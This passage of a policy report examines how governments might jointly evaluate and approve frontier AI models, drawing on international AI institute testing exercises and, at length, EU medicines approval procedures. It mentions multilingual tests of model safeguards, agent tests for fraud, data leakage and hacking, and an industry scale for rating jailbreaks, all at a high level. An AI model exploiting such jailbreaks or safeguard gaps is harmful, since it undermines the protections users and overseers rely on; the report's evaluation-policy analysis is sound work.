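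Both institutes belong to a wider group that began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. A year later it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States (UK AI Security Institute, 2026). The new name, which drops "safety" and puts measurement first, is a reasonable summary of what the members do.

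The network has published three joint exercises. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study that records each institute's role in them, found none after July 2025.

In the November 2024 pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, on several languages, and on whether it made things up when it should have answered from a given text. These tests covered ordinary abilities of a language model rather than dangerous ones, such as helping someone make a weapon. That suited a first attempt at running the same tests in three places.

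In a February 2025 exercise, Singapore, Japan and Britain led a test of how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). The institutes tested two models in ten languages and found that the safeguards worked better in some languages than in others. This is a practical reason to use more than one evaluator for a joint approval, because an authority that works in English could approve a model whose safeguards fail in Swahili.

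The July 2025 exercise moved on to agents, AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. According to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, the 2026 report on the exercise, Singapore led tests in nine languages for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led tests of hacking ability. Every member except the United States took part. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the hacking tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), so it had some practical experience of evaluating agents a year before its enforcement powers began.

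The participants were more interested in the method than in the models' scores. In the fraud and leakage strand, two models acted as agents while two others judged their behaviour, and human annotators then checked the same material. A model's result can change at any of these points, for example if a judge model misreads a conversation in one language or an annotator disagrees with it about what counts as a leak.

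Evaluators could easily disagree about the same agent. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gives the example of an agent that books a flight. An evaluator who checks only whether the booking is right would pass the agent, while one who reads every step might find a serious mistake along the way. Both reports would be accurate, but if the evaluators worked in Ottawa and Tokyo, their governments could end up in a dispute over a difference in method.

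Singapore and South Korea have since tried to find out how much such differences matter. Their institutes tested whether agents leak data during 12 routine tasks, such as taking on a new employee. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) explains that the institutes agreed on the main features of the software around the model and on the evaluation criteria, but each built its own test environment. If findings differ in a design like this, the test environment is a likely cause.

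A joint approval procedure would need a lot of this work on test methods. A concerned authority that repeats a test and gets a worse score has to know whether it has found a danger or merely built a different test. Authorities would do best to agree on how to tell the difference before a model arrives, when no company is waiting and no government has taken a position.

### When the tests depend on Washington

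Of the two institutes that tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, the American one became CAISI and then, in 2026, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. According to the Associated Press, it has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

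Britain's AI Security Institute has the money and the staff, but it needs developers' consent to test their models. In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until the US government had tested them. A senior official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, which it said was available only to certain American organisations. But the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

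The White House changed its mind within weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a Telegraph report of 11 October that American developers could again share models with the institute before release. But if Britain had built its approval procedure on this access, the procedure would have had to stop in September, and nothing prevents another reversal. A treaty could guarantee foreign evaluators access to American models. A rule that no model goes on sale in Britain until the institute has tested it could also secure access, though Britain would have to be willing to go without untested models.

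### The September call for control

On 22 September 2026 the Dutch government published *A call for control of frontier AI models*, a joint statement by leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists signatories including the German chancellor and the prime ministers of Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore.

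The signatories want the law to require companies to test models before launch. They also want companies to give qualified outside experts enough access to assess the models' risks, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They ask United Nations members to consider a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene governments when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds.

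This is the closest a large group of governments has come to asking for joint control, but it does not ask for joint approval. Outside experts would evaluate models, but the signatories don't specify who would choose the experts or whether a bad assessment would stop a release. The new body could call a meeting about a dangerous model, but a later treaty would have to settle what the governments could do there and whether a majority could bind the rest. The Commission also signed, although the EU's own AI Act lets developers release models without anybody's permission.

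The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. Countries that didn't sign are not necessarily opposed. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said in the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20, the group of major economies. But without the United States and China, the signatories would have little direct power over most frontier developers. They could control access to their own markets, which are valuable because the signatories include Germany, Canada and Australia.

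### Nuclear inspectors and financial regulators

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors verify that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, is one of two existing organisations that often serve as models for a new body. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by OpenAI's leaders, suggests an equivalent for AI that could inspect the most powerful systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment.

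That last power goes beyond those of the IAEA, which leaves the licensing of nuclear reactors to national regulators. If its inspectors find a breach, its board of 35 countries can report it to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain each have a veto. An AI body modelled closely on the IAEA would therefore have shared evaluators whose findings other governments could trust, but each government would still make its own decisions about releases. Its job would also be harder than the IAEA's, because enriched uranium is difficult to make and hide, while a copy of a model's weights fits on a few disks.

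Canada's idea is a technology stability board modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, chaired from 2011 to 2018. The plan remained unconfirmed as of 3 December 2026, so the new board's powers are unknown.

The G20 set up the Financial Stability Board in 2009, after the financial crisis. It brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators from 24 countries and the EU, along with international financial bodies. They monitor risks, agree on standards and review one another's progress in applying them. The plenary, in which all members sit, decides by consensus, so a majority cannot bind a minority. The board's charter creates no legal rights or obligations. If a member ignores a standard it agreed to, the others can do little more than criticise it in a published review.

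The board still has some influence. Every year it publishes a list of the banks whose failure would endanger the world's financial system, and regulators make those banks hold extra capital under national law. Members of an AI board could similarly agree that a model needs stronger safeguards, and each national authority would then impose them as far as its own law allowed. National institutes would presumably do the testing.

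The main attraction of such a board is that governments that won't accept a binding vote might well join it. It would work best for slow problems, such as setting common test standards. It would be less suited to a disputed release, because the developer wants an answer within weeks and one country's refusal to agree would leave the board with no position. Of the four grades of commitment, the board would produce joint opinions. Banks have a reason to care about the financial board's opinions, because investors and foreign regulators read them, but an AI developer might have less to lose by ignoring the proposed board's opinions.

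### Standards from the industry

American developers are working on standards of their own. After the Fable 5 shutdown, Anthropic began drafting a common way to rate jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposed score has four parts:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn it into a real attack;
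- how easily other people could find it.

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would have received a very low first score because other models could do the same things. Government officials might have scored it differently. With a shared scale, the company and the officials would at least have seen where they disagreed, which would be just as useful to two national authorities as to a company and a ministry.

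A US standards body could maintain such a scale and extend it to other risks. Anthropic has also promised to work towards a voluntary security and evaluation standard shared by frontier developers. Developers, or testers they hire, would do much of the evaluating, and the results would bind a company only if it agreed or Congress made them compulsory. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. In September leading developers signed a voluntary safety pact with Trump, who asked them for "tremendous self-policing". By November the administration had not said how it would check compliance. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, an American legal institute, objects that self-policing weakens independent checks on systems that can cause real harm.

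An industry standard would be useful to foreign governments mainly as a source of tests, because those governments would have no vote on it and the companies seeking approval would write it.

### The American refusal and the talks with China

When Burnham argued in New York for "a single set of global principles and standards", Trump dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. His administration has treated early access to American models as Washington's to grant. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence institute RUSI, describes the executive order as giving the US government an exclusive preview, ahead of any other partner.

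The refusal is partly ideological and partly practical. The Fable 5 directive took effect worldwide without anyone else's agreement. A government that can already do this gains little from letting others vote, and they might block an American product or approve one that Washington wanted to stop.

This position leaves a gap for Chinese models, because an American export order can't stop the use of a model that a Chinese company runs in China or whose weights it has published. On 25 September, three days after the call for control, the US government announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). An incident channel lets one government warn the other when something has gone wrong, but it doesn't require either to show the other a model before release or to wait for an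 answer.

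## New medicines in the EU: one committee of national experts, one decision

A channel for warnings leaves each government free to make its own decisions. EU governments gave up that freedom for many new medicines in 1995, when the European Medicines Agency (EMA) opened and the centralised procedure began. A company using this procedure sends one application to EMA. A committee of national experts evaluates the medicine and recommends approval or refusal, and the European Commission then decides for the whole EU.

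The procedure is compulsory for gene therapies, most medicines made by biotechnology, medicines for rare diseases, and new substances for treating certain illnesses such as cancer and Alzheimer's disease. For many other medicines, companies can choose between this procedure and one in which a single country assesses the medicine for the others.

### Who sits on the committee

EMA organises the evaluation, but scientists at national medicines agencies do most of it. EMA's *Committee for Medicinal Product for Human Use Rules of Procedure* (2024) describes the agency's job as coordinating the scientific resources that Member States make available. This committee, usually called the CHMP, prepares EMA's opinion on each medicine.

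Each of the 27 Member States nominates one member and one alternate. The committee can add up to five more experts in fields where it lacks knowledge, such as statistics. Norway and Iceland also send members, who state their position but have no vote.

Most committee members work for their country's medicines agency, but they sit as experts, and governments may not give them instructions that conflict with that role. This rule protects a member from a health minister who wants a particular result. It probably does less to make members independent of their own agencies, whose staff help them read the files.

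The committee tries to reach a consensus. If it can't, an opinion needs the support of more than half of all members entitled to vote, or 17 when all 32 voting seats are filled. Absences therefore make a majority harder to reach. Malta's member has the same single vote as Germany's.

### From application to opinion

The committee chooses two of its members as lead evaluators, whom EMA calls the rapporteur and the co-rapporteur. Each works with a team of assessors, normally from their own national agency. The two teams assess the same file separately.

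The evaluation may take up to 210 days, but EMA counts only the days on which its experts are working on the file. By day 80, each team has written its own report. Even the blank form for this report, EMA's *Rapporteur day 80 critical assessment report* (2021), is 109 pages long.

Every committee member receives both reports. A few members act as peer reviewers and check how the teams reached their conclusions and whether the arguments are sound. At a meeting, the teams, the reviewers and other members work through their differences and combine the two reports into one, as EMA's *The evaluation of medicines, step-by-step* explains. The full committee then discusses the combined report and adopts it by day 120, together with a list of questions for the company.

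At this point the 210-day clock stops, and the company generally has up to three months to answer. The lead evaluators then analyse the answers and update the report, which the committee adopts by day 180. There is usually a further list of unresolved issues, which stops the clock again for about a month.

If major objections remain, the company can appear before the committee in person to address them. The committee can also consult outside specialists, including doctors and patients. By day 210 it must adopt an opinion, which covers which patients should get the medicine, the text of the leaflet and any further studies the company must do.

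A separate committee on drug safety appoints its own pair of lead evaluators to examine how the company plans to manage risks after approval. If the CHMP agrees, national inspectors can also visit the factory or the sites where the company ran its trials.

For medicines of major public health interest, the limit can fall to 150 days. If EMA misses a deadline, the medicine stays off the market by default.

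The paired teams are the most distinctive part of the design. The committee can be fairly confident that a weakness in a trial is real if both teams find it independently. If only one does, the other members know what to examine more closely. But both teams start from evidence that the company has selected and submitted, so a second reading may not reveal what is missing from the file.

The Council of the EU's *Regulation laying down Union procedures for the authorisation and supervision* (2026), the compromise text that negotiators agreed for the new EU medicines law, would let the committee use evidence from other sources as well as the company's. Under this text, the committee "may" appoint a second lead evaluator, so paired assessment depends on EMA's practice and not on a legal duty. A group of AI authorities that wanted two independent evaluations of every model would do well to make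 them compulsory, since the second could easily be dropped when staff are short.

### Published dissent

When committee members disagree, those in the minority can put their reasons in writing. EMA attaches these statements, with the members' names, to the opinion and later publishes them with its assessment report.

A dissent has no legal effect, so the dissenting member's country has to accept the medicine like any other. But doctors, patients and foreign regulators can see from the dissenting statement which parts of the evidence experts found unconvincing, and writing one gives a member who expects to be outvoted some reason to argue carefully. It also exposes weak objections, because a member who opposed a medicine for reasons unrelated to science would have to sign a scientific argument for doing so.

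### A second look by new evaluators

A company that disagrees with the opinion has 15 days to request a re-examination. The committee then appoints two new lead evaluators, who consider only the points the company raised. They have up to 60 active days, after which the committee adopts its final opinion.

In a re-examination, the company can reanalyse data the committee already had, argue that the committee misjudged them, or ask for a group of outside experts to be consulted, but it can't bring new evidence. This keeps re-examination from becoming a second chance for companies that applied too early.

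The same committee still makes the final decision, so many members will be reconsidering their own earlier view. A separate appeal body would be more independent, but it would need other specialists who understood the disease and had no ties to the company. Appointing new lead evaluators is a reasonable compromise.

### One decision for every country

After receiving EMA's opinion, the Commission prepares a draft decision, and a committee of Member States votes on it before the Commission signs it. If the draft departs from EMA's opinion, the Commission has to explain why in detail. In practice, the Commission nearly always follows EMA.

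A Commission authorisation gives the company the same rights in each Member State as a national approval would, and a refusal bans the medicine in all of them. The Danish agency therefore can't license a medicine the Commission has refused, even if the Danish committee member voted for it.

National governments still decide whether their health systems will pay for a medicine, and a company may choose not to sell it where the price is too low. In an emergency, a Member State can also suspend a medicine's use on its own territory to protect public health, but it must give its reasons to the Commission and EMA by the next working day. This lets a country react to a sudden danger without giving it a permanent veto. A company can challenge the final decision in the EU courts.

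### Fees, conflicts of interest and trade secrets

Companies pay EMA a fee for examining an application, and fees provide most of the agency's income. EMA uses part of this money to pay for the lead evaluators' work, under written contracts with the evaluators or, more often, the national agencies that employ them.

The company whose medicine is under review ultimately pays for the review, but it doesn't choose the evaluators or pay them directly, and the fee is due whatever the result. This is better than the AI Act's check on certain biometric systems, where the provider pays the testing body directly. The fees still make national agencies partly dependent on a steady supply of applications from industry.

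Members and experts must declare their interests. Under the Council's text, nobody can lead an evaluation if they have an interest that could even appear to affect their impartiality, and the committee can replace a lead evaluator if it later learns of such an interest.

The rule is hardest to apply in small fields. A rare disease may have only a handful of specialists, and most of them may have worked on trials for drug companies. The text allows these specialists to comment before the committee finishes its assessment, but excludes them from the discussions and the decision. AI authorities would face the same difficulty, because many of the people who best understand frontier models work, or have worked, for the companies that build them.

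An expert's conflict of interest can invalidate a decision. In March 2024 the Court of Justice annulled the refusal to authorise Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence, partly because an expert consulted during the re-examination had been a principal investigator for a competing product.

Trade secrets are handled more simply. Evaluators see the full file and must keep it confidential, even after they leave. EMA publishes its assessment reports after removing commercially confidential information, and it gives its reasons for refusals as well as approvals, so the public can follow most of the argument without learning how to manufacture the drug. A leaked file could still cost a company a lot of money, but it wouldn't by itself release a dangerous product, as leaked model weights might.

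### Lecanemab

The Alzheimer's drug lecanemab, which the Japanese company Eisai sells as Leqembi, went through almost every stage of this procedure. It is an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with the disease. Eisai applied to EMA in January 2023.

In the main trial, 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's received either lecanemab or a placebo for 18 months. On an 18-point scale of dementia symptoms, people on the drug got worse by 1.21 points and those on the placebo by 1.66, so the drug slowed the decline by less than half a point.

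The main danger was swelling and bleeding in the brain, which show up on scans and are called amyloid-related imaging abnormalities. Most cases cause no symptoms, but some are serious. The risk is much higher for people with two copies of a gene called ApoE4. About a third of them had swelling when treated, compared with about 9% of treated patients with one copy or none.

The committee adopted a negative opinion on 25 July 2024, and EMA (2024) announced it the next day. According to Alzheimer Europe (2024), a federation of patient organisations, the committee concluded that the benefit did not outweigh the risk of serious side effects, and it was particularly worried about people with two copies of the gene. Eisai asked for a re-examination on 5 August.

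Eisai then narrowed its request. It removed the data on 274 patients with two copies of the gene (Moran, 2024) and supplied new analyses of the remaining data. On 14 November the committee recommended approval for people with one copy or none (EMA, 2024).

The two opinions are compatible, so the reversal is not evidence that the committee gave in to pressure. The second opinion excluded the patients at highest risk, which improved the balance of benefits and risks. But the reversal suggests that the first evaluation could have reached the same recommendation. The trial data showed the gene's effect on the risk from the start, and recommending the medicine for the smaller group in July would have saved several months.

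Before signing, the Commission asked the committee in January 2025 whether safety information that had emerged since November affected the opinion (Meglio, 2025). It also asked whether the measures to reduce risk were worded clearly enough for doctors to apply them correctly, according to Alzheimer Europe's *European Medicines Agency reaffirms positive opinion on lecanemab to European Commission*. The committee replied in February that its opinion "does not need to be updated", as BioSpace's *Biogen, Eisai Continue Leqembi’s European Rally as CHMP Reaffirms Positive Opinion* reports.

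The Commission authorised lecanemab on 15 April 2025, 27 months after the application. Five of those months came after the committee's positive opinion, although the Commission normally decides within 67 days. The Commission's questions were sensible, since evidence about a medicine keeps accumulating after the committee votes, but the committee did not change its opinion.

### The American and British decisions

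The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was much faster and more permissive. It gave lecanemab a provisional approval in January 2023 based on its effect on amyloid. In June, six outside advisers voted unanimously that the main trial confirmed a benefit to patients, and the FDA granted full approval the next month. Americans with two copies of the gene can take the drug. On the label, the FDA gives its most prominent type of warning and advises doctors to test for the gene first and discuss the risk.

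Britain, which left the EU's medicines system after Brexit, approved lecanemab in August 2024, also only for people with one or no copies of the gene. The same day, the body that advises the National Health Service on value for money said in draft guidance that the benefit was too small to justify the cost.

All three regulators relied mainly on the same trial and don't seem to have disagreed much about what it found. They disagreed about who should decide whether to take a known risk, which further testing would not have settled. The FDA left that decision to patients and their doctors, while the British and European regulators made it for them, at least for patients with two copies, who were about 15% of the trial's participants.

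The case also shows that countries in a joint procedure give up the ability to decide sooner on their own. Britain reached its conclusion in August 2024, three months before the EU's committee reached a similar one and eight months before the Commission authorised the medicine. A Member State that agreed with Britain in August still had to wait for the others.

### How often regulators agree

EMA says that the committee reaches a consensus "most of the time", but its guide to the procedure gives no percentage. Even an exact figure would understate how much the experts disagree. A company can withdraw its application before the committee adopts an opinion, and has good reason to if it expects to lose, so some of the most disputed medicines never reach a final vote. Members who disagree may also go along with the majority when they can't outvote it.

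The US FDA's decisions offer another test, because it separately evaluates many of the same medicines. In a joint analysis published in 2019, the FDA and the European Medicines Agency compared their decisions on 107 applications for new medicines from 2014 to 2016. They agreed on whether to approve the medicine in 91% to 98% of cases, depending on how the cases were counted.

When EMA and the FDA reached different decisions, the most common reason was that they had drawn different conclusions about whether the medicine worked. The next most common was that they had received different clinical data. Companies often apply in the United States first, so EMA may see later results or additional trials, and some of the apparent disagreement comes from this difference in timing.

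These rates are high, but the two agencies could agree and both be wrong, because they both depend on studies that the company designed and they talk to each other regularly. Most applications also come from companies that regulators have advised on what to submit. If nearly all applicants have a good case, two competent agencies will agree nearly all the time, and their decisions on the few hard cases will hardly affect the average.

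Regulators that approve the same drug can also differ in their reasoning. *FDA first to global follow-on* looked at cancer drugs that the FDA approved through its faster routes and that other regulators approved later. In 19 of 28 European approvals, EMA used the same main trials as the FDA but differed on at least one part of the analysis. The study covered only drugs that both sides approved, so it can't show how often such differences lead to a refusal.

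Medicines for rare diseases are harder to assess because trials are small and the evidence is often thin. Ding, Hopkins and Martin (2026), in *Discordance in orphan drug approvals*, found that American and European outcomes for these medicines increasingly differ. In some cases, the FDA approved a medicine that the EU did not authorise. In the rest, both approved the medicine, but only the United States classed it as a rare-disease drug, a status that brings commercial advantages. Only the first kind of case involves a disagreement about whether patients should have the medicine.

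Together, the studies suggest that expert regulators usually reach the same decision when the evidence is good and the standards are well established. Frontier models are currently more like medicines for rare diseases. Their evaluators have little history to draw on and often use different methods, so AI authorities would probably disagree more than 9% of the time.

### Is the procedure too slow?

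People often complain that Europeans wait longer than Americans for new drugs, and for breast cancer drugs they seem to be right. *FDA and EMA Approvals of New Breast Cancer Drugs* found that the two systems had made the same or very similar decisions, especially since 2009, but that Europe took more than twice as long to get from application to a positive decision. European approval typically came about 12 months after American approval.

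*Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, which covers medicines of all kinds from 2013 to 2023, gives an average gap of only about five weeks. That average offers limited reassurance because the study used a crude measure, subtracting one calendar year from another, and included a drug that Europe approved 11 years before the United States. In the middle half of cases, Europe approved the drug in the same calendar year as the United States or the next one.

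Companies cause a good part of the delay. In 2022 the clock stops lasted longer on average than the assessment, according to Citeline's *EMA Tightens Clock-Stop Rules To Address Impact On Drug Approval Timelines*, and EMA has become stricter with companies that ask for more time. The breast cancer study instead recommends that EMA use its fast-track programmes more often, noting that the FDA uses its own much more widely.

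The criticism is partly right. The procedure is slower than the American one for some important drugs, but much of that time is spent waiting for applicants' answers rather than reconciling 27 countries. Even without clock stops, 210 days would be a long time for an AI developer, because a model at the frontier when the developer applied might no longer be there when the committee gave its opinion.

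### What the new law changes

The EU has just rewritten its medicines law. The Council adopted the reform on 28 September 2026 (Mondaq, *A New Era For EU Pharma*, 2026) and Parliament approved it on 25 November. The text appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 3 December and enters into force on 23 December (RAPS, *EU’s new pharmaceutical legislation to enter into force this month*, 2026). Most of it will not apply until December 2028 (Infosalus, *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica*). Some measures, including those against medicine shortages, start at once, but EMA will continue to evaluate medicines under the 2004 rules until the new procedure applies.

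The standard time limit for an evaluation will fall from 210 active days to 180, while the accelerated limit will stay at 150. A company will have 12 days instead of 15 to request a re-examination, and after an opinion it will no longer be able to withdraw its application on its own initiative.

EMA will also reduce its scientific committees for human medicines from five to two, the CHMP and the drug safety committee (EMA). Working parties will supply expertise on subjects such as children's medicines and rare diseases, but the CHMP will remain responsible for the opinion. Representatives of patients and health professionals will join the CHMP, though they can't serve as lead evaluators.

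Losing 30 days is demanding for national agencies, which have to do the same work in about 14% less time. Al-Faruque (2026) reports in *Euro Convergence* that an audience member at a conference in May asked whether regulators would hire more people or just work faster. An EMA official pointed to training for new assessors and a review of the network's capacity. Another complained that a team waiting for a company's late file can't start on anything else.

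Under the new law, the committee can suspend an application during the first 90 days if the data are too poor or too immature to assess, and end the evaluation if the company doesn't fix the problem in time. This could save more time than the shorter deadline, because evaluators would no longer spend months asking for evidence that doesn't exist yet.

### Do a few agencies dominate?

Every Member State has a vote, but not every national agency can assess a gene therapy. The committee has to consider a country's existing expertise when it chooses a lead evaluator, which favours large and well-funded agencies. The lead evaluator's agency receives the fees and gains experience, which help it win the next assignment, so agencies that rarely lead have fewer chances to catch up.

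Brexit showed how much can depend on one country. Before Britain left, EMA had to transfer more than 370 medicines from British to other countries' lead evaluators, which suggests that the work had been spread very unevenly. The system survived the loss of one of its most active agencies, so the expertise could be replaced.

Unequal workloads don't prove that a few agencies control the results. The lead evaluators need a majority like everyone else, and the peer reviewers and other members can challenge them at several stages. A better test of their influence would be how often the committee rejects a recommendation on which both lead evaluators agree. If it almost never does, most of the 27 countries are in effect trusting two of them. That might still be sensible, provided the same two countries don't always lead.

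## Medicines assessed by one country for others: with and without a binding final step

Most medicines in European pharmacies never went before EMA's committee. Many are generics, copies of drugs whose patents have expired. A company usually asks one country to assess a generic for all the countries where it wants to sell it. The others must accept the result unless they see a serious risk, and if they can't settle a dispute among themselves, the European Commission settles it. Regulators in eastern and southern Africa divide up the work similarly, but their joint assessment ends in a recommendation, and each country then decides whether and when to register the medicine.

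### One country's assessment

In the EU version, the lead evaluator is the "reference Member State". The company chooses it, and also chooses which other countries to involve.

If a country has already approved the medicine, the company uses the mutual recognition procedure. That country sends the others its assessment report, along with the approved label, patient leaflet and summary for doctors. If no country has approved it, the company uses the decentralised procedure, in which the reference state has 120 days to draft the same documents. In both procedures, the concerned authorities have 90 days to accept the documents. If they all do, each country issues its own approval within 30 days, so the company gets matching national approvals instead of a single European one.

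Letting the company choose the lead evaluator is risky because agencies earn fees from leading, and a company could apply to whichever agency it expects to be the quickest or least strict. The main protection is the other countries' right to object, and how well that works depends largely on which grounds for objection the law allows.

The rules are in the EU's 2001 medicines directive, which should govern most applications until the new medicines law replaces it in late 2028.

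### The only ground for refusal

Under Article 29 of *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), a concerned authority can withhold its acceptance only because of a "potential serious risk to public health", a phrase the directive leaves the Commission to define. The authority must explain its reasons in detail to the reference state, the other countries involved and the company.

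The European Commission's *Guideline on the definition of a potential serious risk to public health* (2006) describes a significant probability that a serious hazard from the medicine, in its proposed use, will affect public health. A hazard is serious if, for example, it could kill someone, put them in hospital, disable them permanently or cause a birth defect. According to the guideline, such a risk exists mainly in five circumstances:

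- **Efficacy:** the data don't support the claims for the medicine, or the maker of a generic hasn't shown that it is equivalent to the original.
- **Safety:** the evidence doesn't show that the label deals properly with every potential safety problem, or the level of risk is unacceptable in itself.
- **Quality:** the production and control methods can't guarantee that there will be no major defect.
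- **Overall balance:** the benefits don't outweigh the risks.
- **Information:** the text for doctors or patients is misleading or wrong, so they can't be sure of using the medicine safely.

This ground is wider than its name suggests. It covers a pill that does nothing, even though such a pill isn't hazardous in the everyday sense. It also covers the overall balance of benefits and risks, which the reference state already judged when it approved the medicine, so a concerned authority that honestly judges that balance differently has a valid objection.

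The guideline is stricter about the arguments an authority may use. A concerned authority isn't supposed to ask whether the first country's decision could be improved. It can't rely on its own administrative or scientific requirements or on national policy. A company's departure from the EU's scientific guidelines doesn't automatically create a serious risk. The authority has to weigh the medicine's benefits and consider whether practical measures could reduce the risk. It may, however, raise risks it knows of from its own country that are missing from the company's file.

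*Medicines and public health risks* (2006), from the independent French drug bulletin Prescrire, called the definition "minimalist" and complained that the Commission was protecting the free movement of goods. The complaint is right about the guideline's stated purpose, which is to limit the number and variety of objections. It seems less convincing about the effect, because an authority with evidence that a medicine is poorly tested can fit its case under at least one of the five headings, though it must be ready to defend that case before other experts.

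### From an objection to a binding decision

Suppose a company wants to sell a generic epilepsy drug in Sweden, Poland, Portugal and Italy, and chooses Sweden as the reference state. Sweden's assessors conclude that the body absorbs the generic the same way it absorbs the original. Poland and Portugal agree. Italy points out that the company tested the drug only on volunteers with empty stomachs, and argues that patients who take it after a meal might absorb too little and have seizures. The guideline lists inadequate proof of equivalence as a ground for objection, so Italy's objection is admissible.

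The dispute goes first to the coordination group, where each Member State has a representative. EMA runs the group's secretariat, and the Commission can attend. The four countries must use their "best endeavours" to agree within 60 days, and the company can put its case in person or in writing. The others can't outvote Italy at this stage, so they have to persuade it, perhaps by adding an instruction to the leaflet to take the drug before eating. If they succeed, Sweden records the agreement and closes the procedure.

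If Italy isn't persuaded, the countries send EMA a detailed statement of what they disagree about and why. EMA's committee for human medicines, which can decide by majority, has 60 days to give an opinion. The company can ask for a re-examination. The Commission prepares a draft decision within 15 days of receiving the opinion, and national governments vote on it under the examination procedure. Once the Commission adopts the decision, all four countries have 30 days to bring their approvals into line with it.

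During the arbitration, countries that accepted the assessment (here Sweden, Poland and Portugal) can approve the drug if the company asks them to. Italy therefore can't keep the drug from Polish patients simply by prolonging the argument. But if the Commission sides with Italy, the three countries have to withdraw any approvals they have already given.

Early approval is tolerable for a medicine because pharmacies can return it. AI authorities that copied the early-approval rule would have to limit it to models that stay on the developer's servers, since nobody can recall published weights.

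Companies start hundreds of these procedures a year, and usually only a handful end in arbitration at EMA. In EMA's *Annexes 2025 annual report*, the overview of the year's referrals for human medicines takes up a single page, even though it includes referrals that began for other reasons.

The low number doesn't mean national agencies nearly always agree. Some objectors presumably change their minds, some get the label they wanted, and some decide the dispute isn't worth the trouble. The prospect of arbitration probably affects all these negotiations, because an authority that expects to lose at EMA has good reason to compromise in the coordination group.

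### What happened when Britain refused

A country can also try to avoid the procedure. In 2000 the drug company Synthon obtained Danish approval for its version of the antidepressant paroxetine, then asked Britain, then an EU member, to recognise that approval. The British authority refused because Synthon's product used a different salt of the active ingredient. Under British policy, this made it too different from the original for the simplified type of application that Denmark had accepted.

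The Court of Justice ruled against Britain in 2008. A country could refuse recognition only because of a risk to public health, so the British authority had no right to reopen Denmark's classification of the product. The Court added that the breach was serious enough to make Britain liable for damages.

In the EU, a national agency that ignores a binding rule can therefore cost its government money. But the ruling came almost eight years after the Danish approval, a long time to wait for a generic. A group of countries without a common court would need some other way to penalize refusals.

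### Clinical trials: a shared conclusion with a way out

Before a company can apply to sell a new medicine, it needs permission to test it on people. The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation uses a lead evaluator for this as well, but lets the other countries opt out. It has covered every clinical trial in the EU since 31 January 2025, according to EMA's *Key achievements in 2025*. EMA's *Key figures in 2025* reports nearly 13,000 initial applications and more than 10,600 authorised trials since the common portal opened in 2022.

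The company or university that runs the trial files one application for all the countries where it wants to recruit patients. One of these countries, the "reporting Member State", assesses the scientific part. It examines whether the expected benefits justify the risks to participants and whether the trial will produce reliable data. The other countries comment on a draft, and the reporting state then issues one conclusion for all of them.

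Each country separately assesses the local part. This covers the consent forms, payments to participants, insurance, and whether the hospitals and doctors are suitable.

If the scientific conclusion is positive, another country can still reject it on one of three grounds:

- participants would get worse treatment than patients normally receive in that country;
- the trial would break national law on certain sensitive products, such as those made from human cells or used for abortion;
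- the country raised concerns during the assessment about participants' safety or the reliability of the data, and still holds them.

The country has to justify its disagreement in detail, but nobody arbitrates, and the trial goes ahead elsewhere. A country can also refuse because of problems in the local part or, if its law provides for this, because an ethics committee has objected.

Under the regulation, a negative scientific conclusion counts as a refusal in every country involved, though the applicant can revise the trial and apply again. If a country doesn't announce its decision in time, the shared scientific conclusion becomes its decision, so a country that wants to stay out of an approved trial has to say so before the deadline.

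The opt-out works partly because clinical trials are easy to separate by country. If Ireland opts out, researchers recruit no patients there, and a trial in Belgium can continue with little effect on people in Ireland. An AI model available in a neighbouring country is harder to keep out. The division between scientific and local questions would suit AI better, because authorities could share the tests for dangerous abilities while each judged how the model behaves in its own languages and under its own laws.

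### Joint reviews in East Africa

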